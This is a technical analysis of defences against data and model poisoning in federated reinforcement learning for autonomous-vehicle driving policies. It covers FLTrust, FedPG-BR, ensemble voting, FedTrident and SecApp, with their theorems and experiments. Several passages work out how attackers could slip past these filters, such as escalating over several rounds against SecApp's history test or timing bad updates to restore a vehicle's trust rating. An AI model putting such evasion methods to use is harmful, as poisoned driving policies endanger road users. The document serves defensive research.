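When honest updates are noisy, the policy stops improving under the median, and it gets worse faster under the trimmed mean and Krum than under the plain average. The plain average is still the worst choice overall, because an attacker can shift it by any amount.

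Krum's guarantee doesn't cover noise like this. Blanchard and colleagues require n to be greater than 2f + 2 and the typical error of an honest update to be small compared with the gradient. With three attackers among ten vehicles, their limit is about 11% of the gradient's length. Even the tighter set of seven values has a typical error of 30%, above its limit of about 14%. Vehicles would have to collect four times as many trajectories to halve the error. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a guarantee for a slightly different Krum that tolerates any minority of attackers. The squared error is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the variance of the honest updates, which is 10.5 times with three attackers in ten and 18 times with four.

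The median and the trimmed mean are also weaker in large neural networks, because an attacker can shift every parameter a little without standing out in any of them. Shifting 10,000 parameters by the same small amount moves the update 100 times as far as shifting one. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that the error of both rules can therefore grow with the square root of the number of parameters, unless the honest updates meet stricter conditions.

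### A reference gradient of the server's own

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, blame the weakness of these rules on the lack of anything that the server knows to be honest. Their remedy is a small, clean dataset that the server collects itself and uses to compute its own update, g₀, in every round. Each vehicle's update gets a trust score t_i, and the combined update is a weighted average:

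$$g=\frac{\sum_i t_i\,\dfrac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i}{\sum_i t_i},\qquad t_i=\max\big(0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0.5 when they are 60 degrees apart, and zero or less when they are 90 degrees or more apart, in which case the server gives the update no weight. The fraction rescales every update to the length of g₀, so multiplying a poisoned update by a large number does not increase its influence.

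FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority. In a test on handwritten digits with 60% of participants malicious, its error rate was 4%, the same as plain averaging without an attack, although the server had fewer than 100 examples of its own. An attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error on the same task from 10% to 90%. FLTrust does need the server's data to be similar to the participants' data. It also accepts harmful updates that point in roughly the same direction as the server's own update, such as those that planted the red-square backdoor in Garg and colleagues' path-prediction model.

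To use FLTrust for a driving policy, the server would need trajectories instead of labelled examples, and many of them to keep the noise low. Suppose the noise in each update is s times as long as the true gradient. In a network with thousands of parameters, the noise in two separate updates is nearly orthogonal, so the cosine between two honest updates is about 1/(1 + s²). With s = 3, the cosine is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. An honest vehicle would then get a trust score barely higher than that of a vehicle sending random numbers.

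### Why reinforcement learning strains these rules

Larger batches of trajectories reduce noise, but honest updates also differ because vehicles meet different traffic. Suppose one vehicle in ten has met a leader that brakes hard. It sends a value of 10 for a parameter that controls the response, and the other nine send 0. The average is 1, so the policy learns a little from the event. The median and the trimmed mean are both 0, and Krum picks one of the nine. Under these three rules, the fleet learns nothing from such events until at least half of the vehicles meet a hard-braking leader in the same round.

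How often that happens depends on the batch size. If one trajectory in 50 contains hard braking, a vehicle that records 16 trajectories has a 28% chance of recording one with hard braking, so most of the fleet will not. With 64 trajectories the chance is 73%, and the median begins to reflect the event. Larger batches therefore help the median reflect rare events as well as reducing noise, though very rare events would need very large batches.

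Accepting outliers that might be valuable doesn't solve this, because an attacker can also send 10. HaghighiFard and Coleri (2025), in *Secure Cluster-Based Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, warn that defences that remove suspicious vehicles also remove honest ones with unusual data, reducing both performance and fairness.

### FedPG-BR, a filter designed for policy gradients

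Fan and colleagues designed FedPG-BR in 2021 for this noisier setting. It was the first method for federated reinforcement learning that had a proof of convergence and also tolerated malicious agents. The proof assumes that the gradient from any single trajectory lies within a distance σ of the true gradient. Two honest updates can then never be more than 2σ apart, and averages over many trajectories will usually be much closer. For K agents with B trajectories each, the filter starts from a tighter distance:

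$$T=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{V}{B}},\qquad V=2\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

Here δ limits the chance that some pair of honest updates is further apart than T. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The server finds every update that has more than half of all the updates within distance T. Fan and colleagues call these *vector medians*.
2. It averages the vector medians and takes the one nearest to that average as its reference.
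3. It accepts every update within T of the reference.
4. If it has accepted fewer updates than there should be honest agents, it repeats the first three steps with the looser distance 2σ.
5. It averages the accepted updates.
6. It samples a few trajectories of its own and takes the small, variance-reduced steps described earlier.

With the tighter set of seven values and σ = 0.5, the looser test rejects both values of −8 and accepts all five honest ones. The result is 1.0, exactly the honest average, which none of the three simpler rules achieved. The more spread-out set requires σ = 5, which loosens the test so that the server accepts anything within 10 of its reference. The reference is 0, so both values of −8 pass and the policy moves by −1.57, as it would under plain averaging.

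In the HalfCheetah task, Fan and colleagues found that FedPG-BR with three bad agents in ten did about as well as with ten good ones. This held when the bad agents sent random vectors, acted at random or reversed their gradients. Their convergence theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the final policy after T_r rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\le\frac{2\Psi\,[J^*-J_0]}{T_r B^{1/3}}+\frac{8}{KB}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{1-\alpha}\Big)^2+\frac{96V}{B}\Big(\frac{\alpha\sigma}{1-\alpha}\Big)^2$$

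J* and J₀ are the quality of the best policy and of the starting policy, Ψ is a constant that depends on the task, and α is the malicious fraction. The first term shrinks as training goes on, and the second shrinks as more agents join. The third term comes from the attack. It is zero when no agent is malicious, so the filter does not weaken the guarantee for an honest fleet. When α is above zero, only larger batches reduce this term, not more rounds or more agents. With ten agents, three of them malicious, and 64 trajectories each, the attack term is at least six times σ². This guarantee is weak because σ² is already the largest squared error that a single trajectory can have.

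The theorem also limits how much an attacked fleet gains from its size. Leaving out constants, the attack outweighs the benefit of adding agents once K exceeds 1/α², which is 100 vehicles if 10% are malicious and 11 if 30% are. The same threshold follows from Yin and colleagues' lower bound for simpler learning problems. No aggregation rule can do better in those problems, so a more sophisticated filter would not remove the limit.

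FedPG-BR is now mainly of historical interest and a component of later defences. The 2025 Normalized attack, described earlier, defeats it in the pole-balancing test. The theorem's guarantee did not apply in that test because it requires 10K²B to be no more than e^(B/2). With 30 agents (K) and 16 trajectories each (B), 10K²B is 144,000 and e^(B/2) is about 3,000. Fan and colleagues also assume that all agents face the same environment, which is not true of vehicles in different traffic.

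### Separate policies that vote

Fang and colleagues respond to their own attack with a defence that trains several policies instead of one. The server hashes each agent's identity into a number that is always the same for that agent, and uses these numbers to divide the agents into K groups. Each group trains its own policy with an aggregation rule such as the median or FedPG-BR. To choose an action, a vehicle runs all K policies and combines their outputs. If the actions are discrete, such as "left" and "right", it takes a majority vote.

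An attacker in one group can corrupt only that group's policy. At worst, this moves one vote from the most popular action, x, to the runner-up, y, and narrows the lead by two votes. If v(x) and v(y) are the votes before the attack, the chosen action stays the same with up to

$$n'=\left\lfloor\frac{v(x)-v(y)-\mathbb{1}[y<x]}{2}\right\rfloor$$

malicious agents. The last term in the numerator is 1 if a tie would go to y and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With five groups, a 5–0 vote can withstand two malicious agents, since the worst result is 3–2. A 4–1 vote can withstand one, and a 3–2 vote none. The guarantee applies to one state at a time, and it is weakest where the groups disagree. For a driving policy, those are likely to be rare and dangerous situations, in which some groups have had little practice.

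In the pole-balancing test, the ensemble raised FedPG-BR's score under the Normalized attack from 101.4 to 500, the maximum. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because nine of the 30 agents were malicious and, with five groups, the theorem covers at most two malicious agents. If the groups had six agents each, the chance that all nine attackers would fall into only two groups is about 1 in 6,500, so most groups almost certainly contained an attacker. The aggregation rule inside each group must therefore have provided much of the protection. This is consistent with the ensemble's failure when the groups used plain averaging.

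The defence probably succeeded because chance spreads the attackers unevenly. On average, only about one group in five would have three or more attackers among its six agents and lose its honest majority, and the other groups can outvote it. The defence also worked when 40% of the agents were malicious. The results are encouraging, but they come from particular attacks on simple control tasks, and a future attack could do better without contradicting the theorem.

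Fang and colleagues' formula requires at least 19 groups to guarantee protection against nine attackers, even when the vote is unanimous. With 30 agents, most groups would have one or two members and lose most of the benefit of learning together. Even with five groups of six, each agent needs about 2.9 times as many trajectories as it would in a single group of 30, based on Fan and colleagues' estimate of how learning speeds up with more agents. Every vehicle must also run five networks instead of one.

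### What the guarantee means for braking

Acceleration is a continuous action, so five policies will rarely give exactly the same answer. The vehicle instead takes their *geometric median*, the action with the smallest total distance to the K proposed actions. Write Φ for the combined action before the attack and Φ′ for the one after it. If n′ agents are malicious and n′ is less than K/2, then

$$\lVert\Phi-\Phi'\rVert\le\frac{2w(K-n')}{K-2n'}$$

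where w is the largest distance between any group's proposed action and Φ before the attack. With five groups, the limit is 2.7w for one malicious agent and 6w for two.

Suppose the five policies recommend braking at about 6 m/s² and none differs from the combined action by more than 1 m/s². With two malicious agents, the theorem allows a change of 6 m/s², so the car might not brake at all. The theorem's bound is loose for a single number such as acceleration, because the geometric median of five numbers is their ordinary median, and two corrupted values can't push that outside the range of the other three. The car would still brake at 5 m/s² or harder.

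From 30 m/s, however, braking at 5 m/s² takes 90 metres instead of 75, which is enough to cause a crash if the gap is 80 metres. The limit also depends on how well the honest groups agree, and w could be several m/s² if one group has never learned to brake hard. The theorem compares two actions in the same state, but after one weaker braking action the car is closer to the car ahead than it would have been, so its next action is in a different state. A limit on how far each action can change is useful, but the designer would still have to show that every action within it is safe.

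Fang and colleagues tested continuous actions on the InvertedPendulum task. With trimmed-mean aggregation and agents that acted at random, a single policy scored 152.7 and the ensemble scored the maximum of 1,000. Attacks succeeded again when the vehicle combined the ensemble's actions with an average or a trimmed mean instead of the geometric median.

### Screening designed for vehicles

In studies of vehicle networks, these rules also use a vehicle's past conduct to decide how much the server trusts it. HaghighiFard and Coleri consider vehicles that form local clusters, each with a lead vehicle that combines its members' updates. Each update has to pass two tests, one based on how many standard deviations its length is from the average length, and the other on the angle between the update and the average of all updates. Vehicles with a good record get more weight but face a stricter angle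 test. The method also compares clusters to find groups that have gone wrong together.

In the example of the seven vehicles, both tests fail when used alone. The two values of −8 raise the average length to 3 and the standard deviation to 3.2, so each is only 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and a cut-off of 2 would accept them. The average of all seven updates is negative, so the test of direction would accept the attackers and flag every honest vehicle. A record of past behaviour helps only if it was built before the attack. In simulations with random noise and reversed gradients, HaghighiFard and Coleri found that training converged up to 17% faster with their full method than with simpler tests of length or direction. The simulations did not include attacks designed to evade the method.

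*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) also repairs the model after an attacker is gone. Its vehicles learn to classify road surfaces from camera images. Malicious vehicles change labels in their own data, for example from "water" to "dry", so that the shared model underestimates the danger. The task is supervised learning, and the server can use its structure.

A classifier has one output neuron for each class, and an attack that makes it mistake water for dry mostly affects the neurons for those two classes. The server scores each output neuron by how much the vehicles' updates change it and how much the direction of the change varies between vehicles, and picks the two with the highest scores. It then divides the vehicles into two clusters according to their changes to these neurons, and discards the denser cluster. This step assumes that attackers with a common goal send more similar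 updates than honest vehicles do.

Each vehicle also has a rating, which starts at 0.80 and rises by 0.05 whenever the server judges its update good. The first bad update lowers the rating by 0.15, a second in a row by 0.30 and a third by 0.45, so three in a row reduce it to zero and exclude the vehicle. An attacker that was caught once and then sent three good updates would be back at 0.80. By repeating this pattern, it could stay in the fleet indefinitely and do harm whenever the server failed to spot a bad update. The paper tests attackers that change which labels they falsify, but not attackers that time their bad updates in this way.

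After excluding a vehicle a, the server removes the contributions that it had previously accepted from it:

$$\omega\leftarrow\omega-\frac{1}{M}\sum_t\Delta\omega_a^t$$

Here ω is the shared model, Δω is the vehicle's change to it in round t, and M is the average number of updates the server combined in those rounds. The server needs to store only one running total for each vehicle. The subtraction is approximate because honest vehicles trained on the corrupted model in the meantime, which affected their later updates.

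The tests used 100 simulated vehicles, 30 of them malicious, with 20 taking part in each round. Across six networks and three tasks, the attacks lowered the model's recognition rate for the targeted dangerous class by 43 percentage points under plain averaging. With FedTrident, the rate was 81.1% under attack, compared with 76.3% without any attack. Overall accuracy was 79.1% under attack, compared with 80.3% without one.

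The repair made a clear difference in some cases. A ResNet-18 network classifying road slipperiness recognised 61.0% of the targeted class with detection alone, 75.0% with exclusion added and 88.0% with all three parts. With plain averaging and no attack, it recognised only 72.3%. The subtraction may therefore overshoot and make the model report water too often, which is still an error, though a safer one than missing it.

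*Robust Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Autonomous Vehicles against Poisoning Attacks* (Lam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), another study of supervised learning, used data from real vehicles to train models that detect attacks on a car. The models stayed accurate under poisoning as long as most participants were honest.

FedTrident's detection step would need to change to work on a driving policy. A policy that outputs an acceleration has no pair of neurons for a true label and a false one, so the server would need another way to find the affected parameters. The ratings could carry over directly. The repair could also carry over, but it would be less exact, because a poisoned policy changes how honest vehicles drive and therefore the trajectories they record. Subtracting the attacker's updates would not remove what the fleet learned from those trajectories.

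## SecApp: screening updates by majority and history

SecApp, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose for shared driving policies, combines a majority test from FedPG-BR with a comparison to the *last aggregate*, the combined update that the server used in the previous round. If learning progresses steadily, honest updates should be close to the last aggregate, so the server uses each update's distance from it to decide which updates to average.

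### One round of the filter

The operator sets two numbers before training, a distance ψ and a scaling factor λ. In each round the K vehicles drive in their own copies of the digital twin and send their updates, g₁ to g_K. The server then does the following:

1. It keeps every update that has more than half of all K updates within distance ψ, counting the update itself. This is the majority test.
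2. It averages the updates it has kept and picks the one nearest to that average. This is the *central update*, g\*.
3. It goes back to all K updates, including those that failed the majority test, and applies the history test below.
4. It averages the updates that pass the history test. The result, μ_t, is the new aggregate.
5. It improves the policy with the same variance-reduced steps as FedPG-BR.

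The history test accepts update g_i if

$$\lVert g_i-\mu_{t-1}\rVert\le\lambda\,\lVert g^*-\mu_{t-1}\rVert$$

where μ_{t−1} is the last aggregate. If no update passes the majority test, Zhang and colleagues suggest raising ψ until one does.

SecApp's first two steps match those of Fan and colleagues, who then accept every update within a fixed distance of the central one. SecApp's history test instead accepts every update whose distance from the last aggregate is at most λ times *d*, the distance from the last aggregate to the central update. An update can therefore pass even if it lies on the opposite side of the last aggregate from the central update, although Zhang and colleagues describe the accepted updates as close to the central one.

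The default settings are ψ = 1 and λ = 10, with ten vehicles, 512 trajectories per vehicle and 2,000 rounds. The policy network has about 134,000 parameters, so two updates at a distance of 1 differ by about 0.003 in a typical parameter.

The first round has no previous aggregate, and the published algorithm gives no starting value. If the server used zero, the history test would compare only lengths in that round. An attacker could then send an update up to ten times as long as the central one, in any direction.

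### An attacker that fails one test and passes the next

Suppose four honest vehicles send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1 for a single parameter and an attacker sends 0. The last aggregate was 0.9, and ψ is 0.5. Each honest update passes the majority test because, counting itself, four of the five updates are within 0.5 of it. The attacker's update fails because its nearest neighbour is 0.8 away. The four remaining updates average 1.025, and the closest to that average, 1.0, becomes the central update.

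The central update is 0.1 from the last aggregate, which is 0.9. With λ = 10, the server accepts any update within 1.0 of that aggregate. The attacker's update is 0.9 away and passes, because the history test covers all the participants again. Including the attacker's update lowers the average from 1.025 to 0.82.

Zhang and colleagues' convergence theorem has a condition that would have prevented this:

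$$\lambda\le\frac{\psi-d}{d}$$

Here *d* is 0.1, so λ can be at most 4 and the radius at most 0.4. The four honest updates lie 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 from the last aggregate, and all pass. The server rejects the attacker's update and averages the honest ones to get 1.025.

Restricting the history test to updates that passed the majority test would also exclude this attacker, but it would exclude rare but useful updates from honest vehicles too. Suppose the fifth vehicle is honest, has just met a hard-braking leader and sends 1.8. That update also fails the majority test, and with the loose setting λ = 10 the history test readmits it for the same reason that it readmits the attacker's.

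The radius depends on how far the central update has moved since the last round. The table uses the same honest updates and λ = 10 but changes the last aggregate. It assumes the attacker sends the lowest value the server will accept.

| Last aggregate | Radius with λ = 10 | Lowest accepted value | Resulting average | Largest λ the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.945 | 49 |
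| 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | −2.3 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −4.5 | −0.08 | 0 |

In the first row the server also rejects three of the four honest updates, because the radius has shrunk almost to zero. In the last row the attacker reverses the average. A fixed λ is therefore too strict when learning is steady and too loose when learning changes quickly, while the theorem's limit on λ moves in the opposite direction.

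An attacker can also loosen the filter over several rounds. If the last aggregate is 0.9 and the attacker sends −0.1, the new aggregate is 0.80. The central update is now 0.2 from the aggregate instead of 0.1, so the radius doubles to 2 and the attacker can send −1.2. If the honest updates stay the same and the attacker keeps sending the lowest value the filter accepts, the aggregate falls from 0.80 to 0.58, then 0.10, then −0.97, so one attacker among five reverses the direction of learning in four rounds.

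When the server accepts every honest update and a fraction α of the updates is malicious, each round multiplies the distance *d* by roughly α(1 + λ). Zhang and colleagues' experiments use two attackers among ten vehicles by default, so α = 0.2. The distance then grows if λ is above 4, and with λ = 10 it grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round.

Even so, their policy survived at λ = 10. The strongest attacker they tested knows the rule, sees every update, and tries to push the aggregate as far as possible from its unattacked value. The server rejected nearly all of this attacker's updates. Someone who knows λ, the last aggregate and the central update can calculate exactly what the server will accept, so this attacker evidently did not make full use of what it knew. The slow escalation described above remains untested.

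### A longer memory

SecApp stores one vector for the whole fleet and keeps no record of individual vehicles, so a vehicle that pushes the policy slightly in the same wrong direction every round looks no more suspicious in round 1,000 than in round 1.

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) describes a method that does accumulate such evidence, in which the server averages each participant's gradients over all the rounds so far. Random errors cancel, so after T rounds an honest participant's average should lie within about 1/√T of the average true gradient, up to a constant factor. In the earlier example of a hidden attack, honest updates had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and the attacker sent −2, which is only one standard deviation from the mean in a single round. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation of an honest vehicle's average is 0.3, so the average of an attacker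 that has sent −2 every time is ten standard deviations from the honest mean.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) applies this kind of record to harder optimisation problems, including training neural networks. The server labels participants as good or bad and averages only the updates from good ones. Honest participants never lose the good label. Some attackers inevitably keep it too, but only if they behave so similarly to honest participants that they barely slow convergence.

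Both methods depend on honest participants having the same average gradient in the long run, which vehicles in different traffic don't have. A car that drives mostly in dense traffic would build up a record that differs from the rest of the fleet's, and the difference would look more certain with every round. SecApp avoids this problem because its memory is short and it never penalises a vehicle for past updates.

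### What each step contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested SecApp against eight attacks, with some of its steps removed or changed. MinMax, MinSum and the fake-participant attack, called MPAF here, appeared earlier. FTI is a version of MPAF with weights that make it harder to detect. The Trim attack targets the median and the trimmed mean. The Random attack sends noise, and the History attack sends scaled copies of the attacker's own earlier updates. The Adaptive attack is the fully informed one. The table gives the no-collision rates.

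| Attack | Full SecApp | Central update nearest the median | Majority test only | Central update used alone | No majority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 100% | 100% | 23.17% | 100% | 40.15% |
| Random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| History | 100% | 100% | 29.38% | 100% | 100% |
| MPAF | 100% | 100% | 29.77% | 22.29% | 100% |
| FTI | 100% | 100% | 28.69% | 28.03% | 100% |
| MinMax | 100% | 100% | 26.53% | 19.72% | 100% |
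| MinSum | 100% | 92.45% | 15.10% | 17.61% | 23.19% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 90.81% | 20.96% | 14.63% | 31.93% |

Every version reached 100% without an attack. The history test made the largest difference, and Zhang and colleagues also conclude that it is the most important step. Seven of the eight attacks succeeded when the server averaged everything that passed the majority test, but only three did when it kept the history test and dropped the majority test.

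SecApp's success against MinMax needs explaining, because MinMax updates stay close to honest ones. Let D be the largest distance between any two honest updates. A MinMax update is within D of every honest update. The central update is at distance d from the last aggregate, so if it is honest, the MinMax update is within D + d of that aggregate. With λ = 10, the server rejects only updates more than 10d from the last aggregate, so it can reject the MinMax update only if D is more than 9d.

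The ratio can be this large if the vehicles' updates differ persistently, because they drive in different conditions, while the central update hardly changes from round to round. Each vehicle in these experiments trained in its own variation of the highway. Random noise alone would not produce such a ratio. Because the noise is new each round, the central update would move by about as much as the vehicles' updates differ from each other, and D would usually be less than twice *d*. If persistent differences explain the ratio, the history test depends on a stable central update and would protect less when the policy is changing fast or the noise is high.

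The MPAF result is harder to explain. With the majority test alone, the policy crashed in about 70% of scenarios, even though the test should have removed the attackers' updates and left an honest average. An MPAF attacker amplifies its update by a large factor, and with two attackers among ten vehicles, at most one other vehicle sends anything similar. Either the amplified updates were still small enough to fall within ψ of the honest ones, or the software differed from the published algorithm.

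The ablation omits the most informative comparison, a version of SecApp that differs only in measuring distance from the central update instead of the last aggregate. FedPG-BR, which Zhang and colleagues tested against SecApp, is close to this version but also chooses its thresholds differently.

### Setting λ and ψ without knowing the attack

Zhang and colleagues varied λ and ψ separately, and the table summarises their results. Of the values they tried, only λ = 10 and ψ = 1 stopped all eight attacks.

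| Setting | No attack | Attacks with a 100% no-collision rate | Lowest rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 100% | 0 of 8 | 11.23% (Trim) |
| λ = 1 | 100% | 4 of 8 | 12.34% (MPAF) |
| λ = 10, ψ = 1 | 100% | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| λ = 100 | 100% | 6 of 8 | 22.54% (MinSum) |
| λ = 1,000 | 100% | 4 of 8 | 18.49% (MinSum) |
| ψ = 0.1 | 82.14% | 0 of 8 | 23.62% (Random) |
| ψ = 5 | 100% | 7 of 8 | 34.60% (MinSum) |
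| ψ = 10 | 100% | 5 of 8 | 28.92% (MinSum) |

The failures are abrupt. With ψ = 5, seven attacks still had no effect, but MinSum cut the no-collision rate to 34.60%. An operator who had tested only the other seven would have considered the setting safe. The paper gives a single percentage for each case, and nearly all of them are either 100% or below 50%. Chance variation in a single training run could therefore decide the result, so repeated runs would matter more here than usual.

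Tests without an attacker would not have helped the operator either, because the policy reached 100% for every λ from 0.1 to 1,000 and for every ψ from 1 upwards. The operator could use collision rates from such tests to detect a ψ that is much too small, but not to judge λ.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures at low λ to the loss of honest updates, but without an attack the policy learned well at λ = 0.1. The Random attack results are even harder to reconcile with their explanation. This attack draws every parameter from a distribution with a standard deviation of 100, which over 134,000 parameters gives an update about 36,600 long. At λ = 1, such an update cannot pass the history test unless the central update has moved by a similar amount. Yet the no-collision rate was 22.13% at λ = 1 and 100% at λ = 1,000.

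One possible cause is a round in which no update passes the history test. The algorithm does not specify what the server does then. If the software fell back on averaging all the updates, a strict λ would be disastrous under attack but otherwise harmless, which is the pattern at λ = 0.1. This is a guess, but anyone building the system would have to decide how to handle such a round, and skipping it would be safer than averaging all the updates.

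The theorem offers a way to choose ψ without reference to any attack, by setting it to FedPG-BR's tighter distance, 2σ√(V/B), where σ measures the noise in honest updates and B is the batch size. With ten vehicles and a batch of 512 trajectories, V is 15.7 and ψ is 0.35σ, so the default ψ = 1 corresponds to a σ of about 2.9. Cutting the batch to a quarter would roughly double the right value of ψ.

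σ, the largest possible error of a gradient from a single trajectory, is hard to set because it covers every trajectory that every policy could produce, so nobody can observe it directly. Fan and colleagues had their server estimate it and used 0.06 for pole balancing, 0.07 for the spacecraft-landing task and 0.9 for HalfCheetah. A value that suits one task can therefore be 15 times too large or too small for another. Zhang and colleagues also changed ψ for a second application, in which base stations learn which files to store. They used ψ = 5 there, the value that failed to block MinSum on the highway.

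An operator could instead do a trial run of the training with vehicles it controls, perhaps in the twin, and record the distances between their updates in every round. It could then set ψ just high enough for the majority test to keep nearly all of these updates. It would have to repeat this as training proceeds, since a policy that settles on particular actions produces larger gradients. No choice of ψ prevents an attacker who knows these distances from keeping malicious updates within them.

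For λ, the server can apply the theorem's limit afresh in every round, because it knows both ψ and *d*. The test then becomes simply

$$\lVert g_i-\mu_{t-1}\rVert\le\psi-d$$

and λ disappears as a separate setting. A fixed λ of 10 satisfies the limit only when *d* is at most ψ/11, or 0.09 at the default settings.

The rule fails when the direction of learning changes quickly. If *d* exceeds ψ/2, the central update itself is rejected, and if *d* exceeds ψ, every update is. In those rounds the server could instead accept updates within ψ of the central update, as FedPG-BR does. By the triangle inequality, any update that meets the stricter condition also meets this simpler one, so the history test in the theorem's version of SecApp can only make the filter stricter.

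Zhang and colleagues also tried a λ that changes from round to round, and it kept the no-collision rate at 100% under the Trim and Adaptive attacks. It is calculated as

$$\lambda_t=0.2\,\lambda_{t-1}\,d_t+8$$

This value never falls below 8, and it rises as the central update moves further from the last aggregate. The theorem requires the opposite, so the proof does not support this version, and its success is evidence only about those two attacks.

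An operator should test whatever values it chooses against an attacker that searches for weaknesses in that particular filter, as the Normalized attack of Fang and colleagues does. A fixed list of attacks is less informative because the results can depend heavily on a single attack on the list, as those at ψ = 5 show.

### The convergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that training with SecApp brings the policy gradient down to a certain size. The proof rests on these assumptions:

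- The gradient from any single trajectory is within σ of the true gradient.
- The weights ω in the variance-reduced steps, known as importance weights, have a variance of at most Q.
- A change in the policy's parameters changes the logarithm of an action's probability smoothly, with limits G and M on its first and second derivatives.
- Fewer than half of the vehicles are malicious.
- λ respects the limit above, and the step size is small enough.

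In the notation of FedPG-BR's theorem, with C for a constant that depends on the task, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla J(\theta_a)\rVert^2\le\frac{8C\,[J^*-J_0]}{T_rB^{1/3}}+16\psi^2+\frac{512\,\sigma^2V}{B}$$

The server picks the policy θ_a at random from those it had after each round. The theorem therefore describes an average over all rounds of training and gives no separate guarantee for the final policy that a fleet would use.

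The first term measures how much learning remains and halves when the number of rounds doubles. At 2,000 rounds and 512 trajectories, it equals C[J\* − J₀]/2,000. The second term comes from differences between the accepted updates and the central update, which the limit on λ keeps within ψ. The third comes mainly from the distance between the central update and the true gradient. Running more rounds does not reduce the second or third term.

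To see how large they are, substitute the theorem's value of ψ. Since ψ² = 4σ²V/B, the second term is 64σ²V/B, and the two together come to

$$\frac{576\,\sigma^2V}{B}$$

The theorem sets V = 2 ln(2K/δ) with δ = V/(4B), which gives V = 2 ln(8KB/V). For K = 10 and B = 512, this is V = 2 ln(40,960/V), so V ≈ 15.73. The part that more rounds cannot remove is then 576 × 15.73/512 ≈ 17.7σ².

A bound of this size may be uninformative. A trajectory whose return equals the constant c in the gradient formula has a weight of zero, so its estimated gradient is zero. If such a trajectory is possible, the first assumption puts the true gradient within σ of zero for every policy, even an untrained one. In that case, the bound is informative only if it is below σ².

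This requires B to exceed 576V. Setting B/V to 576 gives V = 2 ln(8 × 10 × 576) ≈ 21.48 and B = 576 × 21.48 ≈ 12,400. Each vehicle would need about 12,400 trajectories per round, 24 times as many as in the experiments. Over 2,000 rounds, ten vehicles would record about 248 million trajectories.

The remaining error does not depend on how many vehicles are malicious, as long as they are a minority, and it stays at 17.7σ² when every vehicle is honest. FedPG-BR has a much better theoretical guarantee. At the same batch size and with a fifth of the vehicles malicious, the remaining error in Fan and colleagues' theorem is about 0.31σ². Without attackers it is 0.0016σ², less than a ten-thousandth of the figure for SecApp.

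The gap comes from the proof and does not necessarily reflect the algorithms. Zhang and colleagues bound the error of the average by the largest error any accepted update could have, which ignores how independent errors cancel. For the same reason, their bound does not improve as the fleet grows. With 1,000 vehicles, V rises to 24.1 and the leftover error to 27σ². A sharper proof could probably give a tighter bound for the same filter.

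The experiments also fall outside the theorem's conditions. They fix λ at 10, and they use 32 trajectories at each variance-reduced step where the proof uses one, although Zhang and colleagues say that the argument extends to larger numbers. The discrepancy in step size is bigger. If G, M and the largest reward are all 1, Q is negligible and a trajectory has 1,500 steps, the theorem's formulas allow a step size of about 10⁻¹², but the experiments used 0.001. Worst-case formulas are often this pessimistic, and training often works with much larger step sizes, but the theorem does not explain why.

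### Assumptions that driving strains

The theorem assumes that all vehicles learn in one shared environment with a single true gradient, but in the experiments their environments differ by design. If two honest vehicles face different traffic, their gradients differ even with unlimited data, and larger batches make the filter less tolerant of that difference. At 12,400 trajectories, where the bound reaches σ², the theorem's ψ has shrunk to σ/12. Honest vehicles whose true gradients differ by more than that could fail the majority test. The success against MinMax may depend on these differences between vehicles.

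Heterogeneity also affects training when nobody attacks. Earlier work that Tun and colleagues cite shows that averaging policies across different environments gives a worse solution the more the environments differ. A filter cannot fix this, because the harm comes from combining honest updates.

The limit on the importance weights is also hard to justify. Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* that nobody can verify it in practice. An importance weight is the ratio of the probabilities that two policies give a whole trajectory, so small differences at each action multiply. If one policy makes each of 1,500 actions 1% more likely than another does, the ratio is about three million.

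### A stationary point and a safe policy

As with FedPG-BR, a small gradient does not make a policy safe, because a bad policy can also be close to a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero. The network in Zhang and colleagues' experiments ends in a sigmoid, a function that flattens towards both ends. A policy stuck near full acceleration would be on the flat part, where a small change in the parameters barely affects the action. Its gradient could therefore be tiny even if the policy makes the car drive into the one ahead.

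Zhang and colleagues call convergence to a stationary point "the best possible guarantee" for reinforcement learning, since the objective is not convex. Ganesh and colleagues had already proved more two years earlier. Their theorem compares the final policy with the best one:

$$J^*-J(\theta_{T_r})\le\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log T_r}{K\,T_r}}+\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log K+\log T_r}{T_r}}\right)$$

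ε measures how closely the network can represent what it needs to learn, and is small for large networks. κ measures how far malicious updates can shift the aggregation rule. Both later terms, including the one due to the attack, shrink towards zero with more rounds, while the corresponding error in SecApp's bound remains.

The improvement comes from using history differently. Each vehicle keeps a running estimate of the gradient, corrects it whenever the policy changes, and gives each new trajectory less weight than the one before. Random errors average out, so honest estimates become more alike over time, with their differences shrinking roughly as 1/√T_r. After 2,000 rounds, their noise is about 45 times smaller than at the start. An attacker therefore has to hide among increasingly similar updates, and the server needs only a standard rule such as the trimmed mean.

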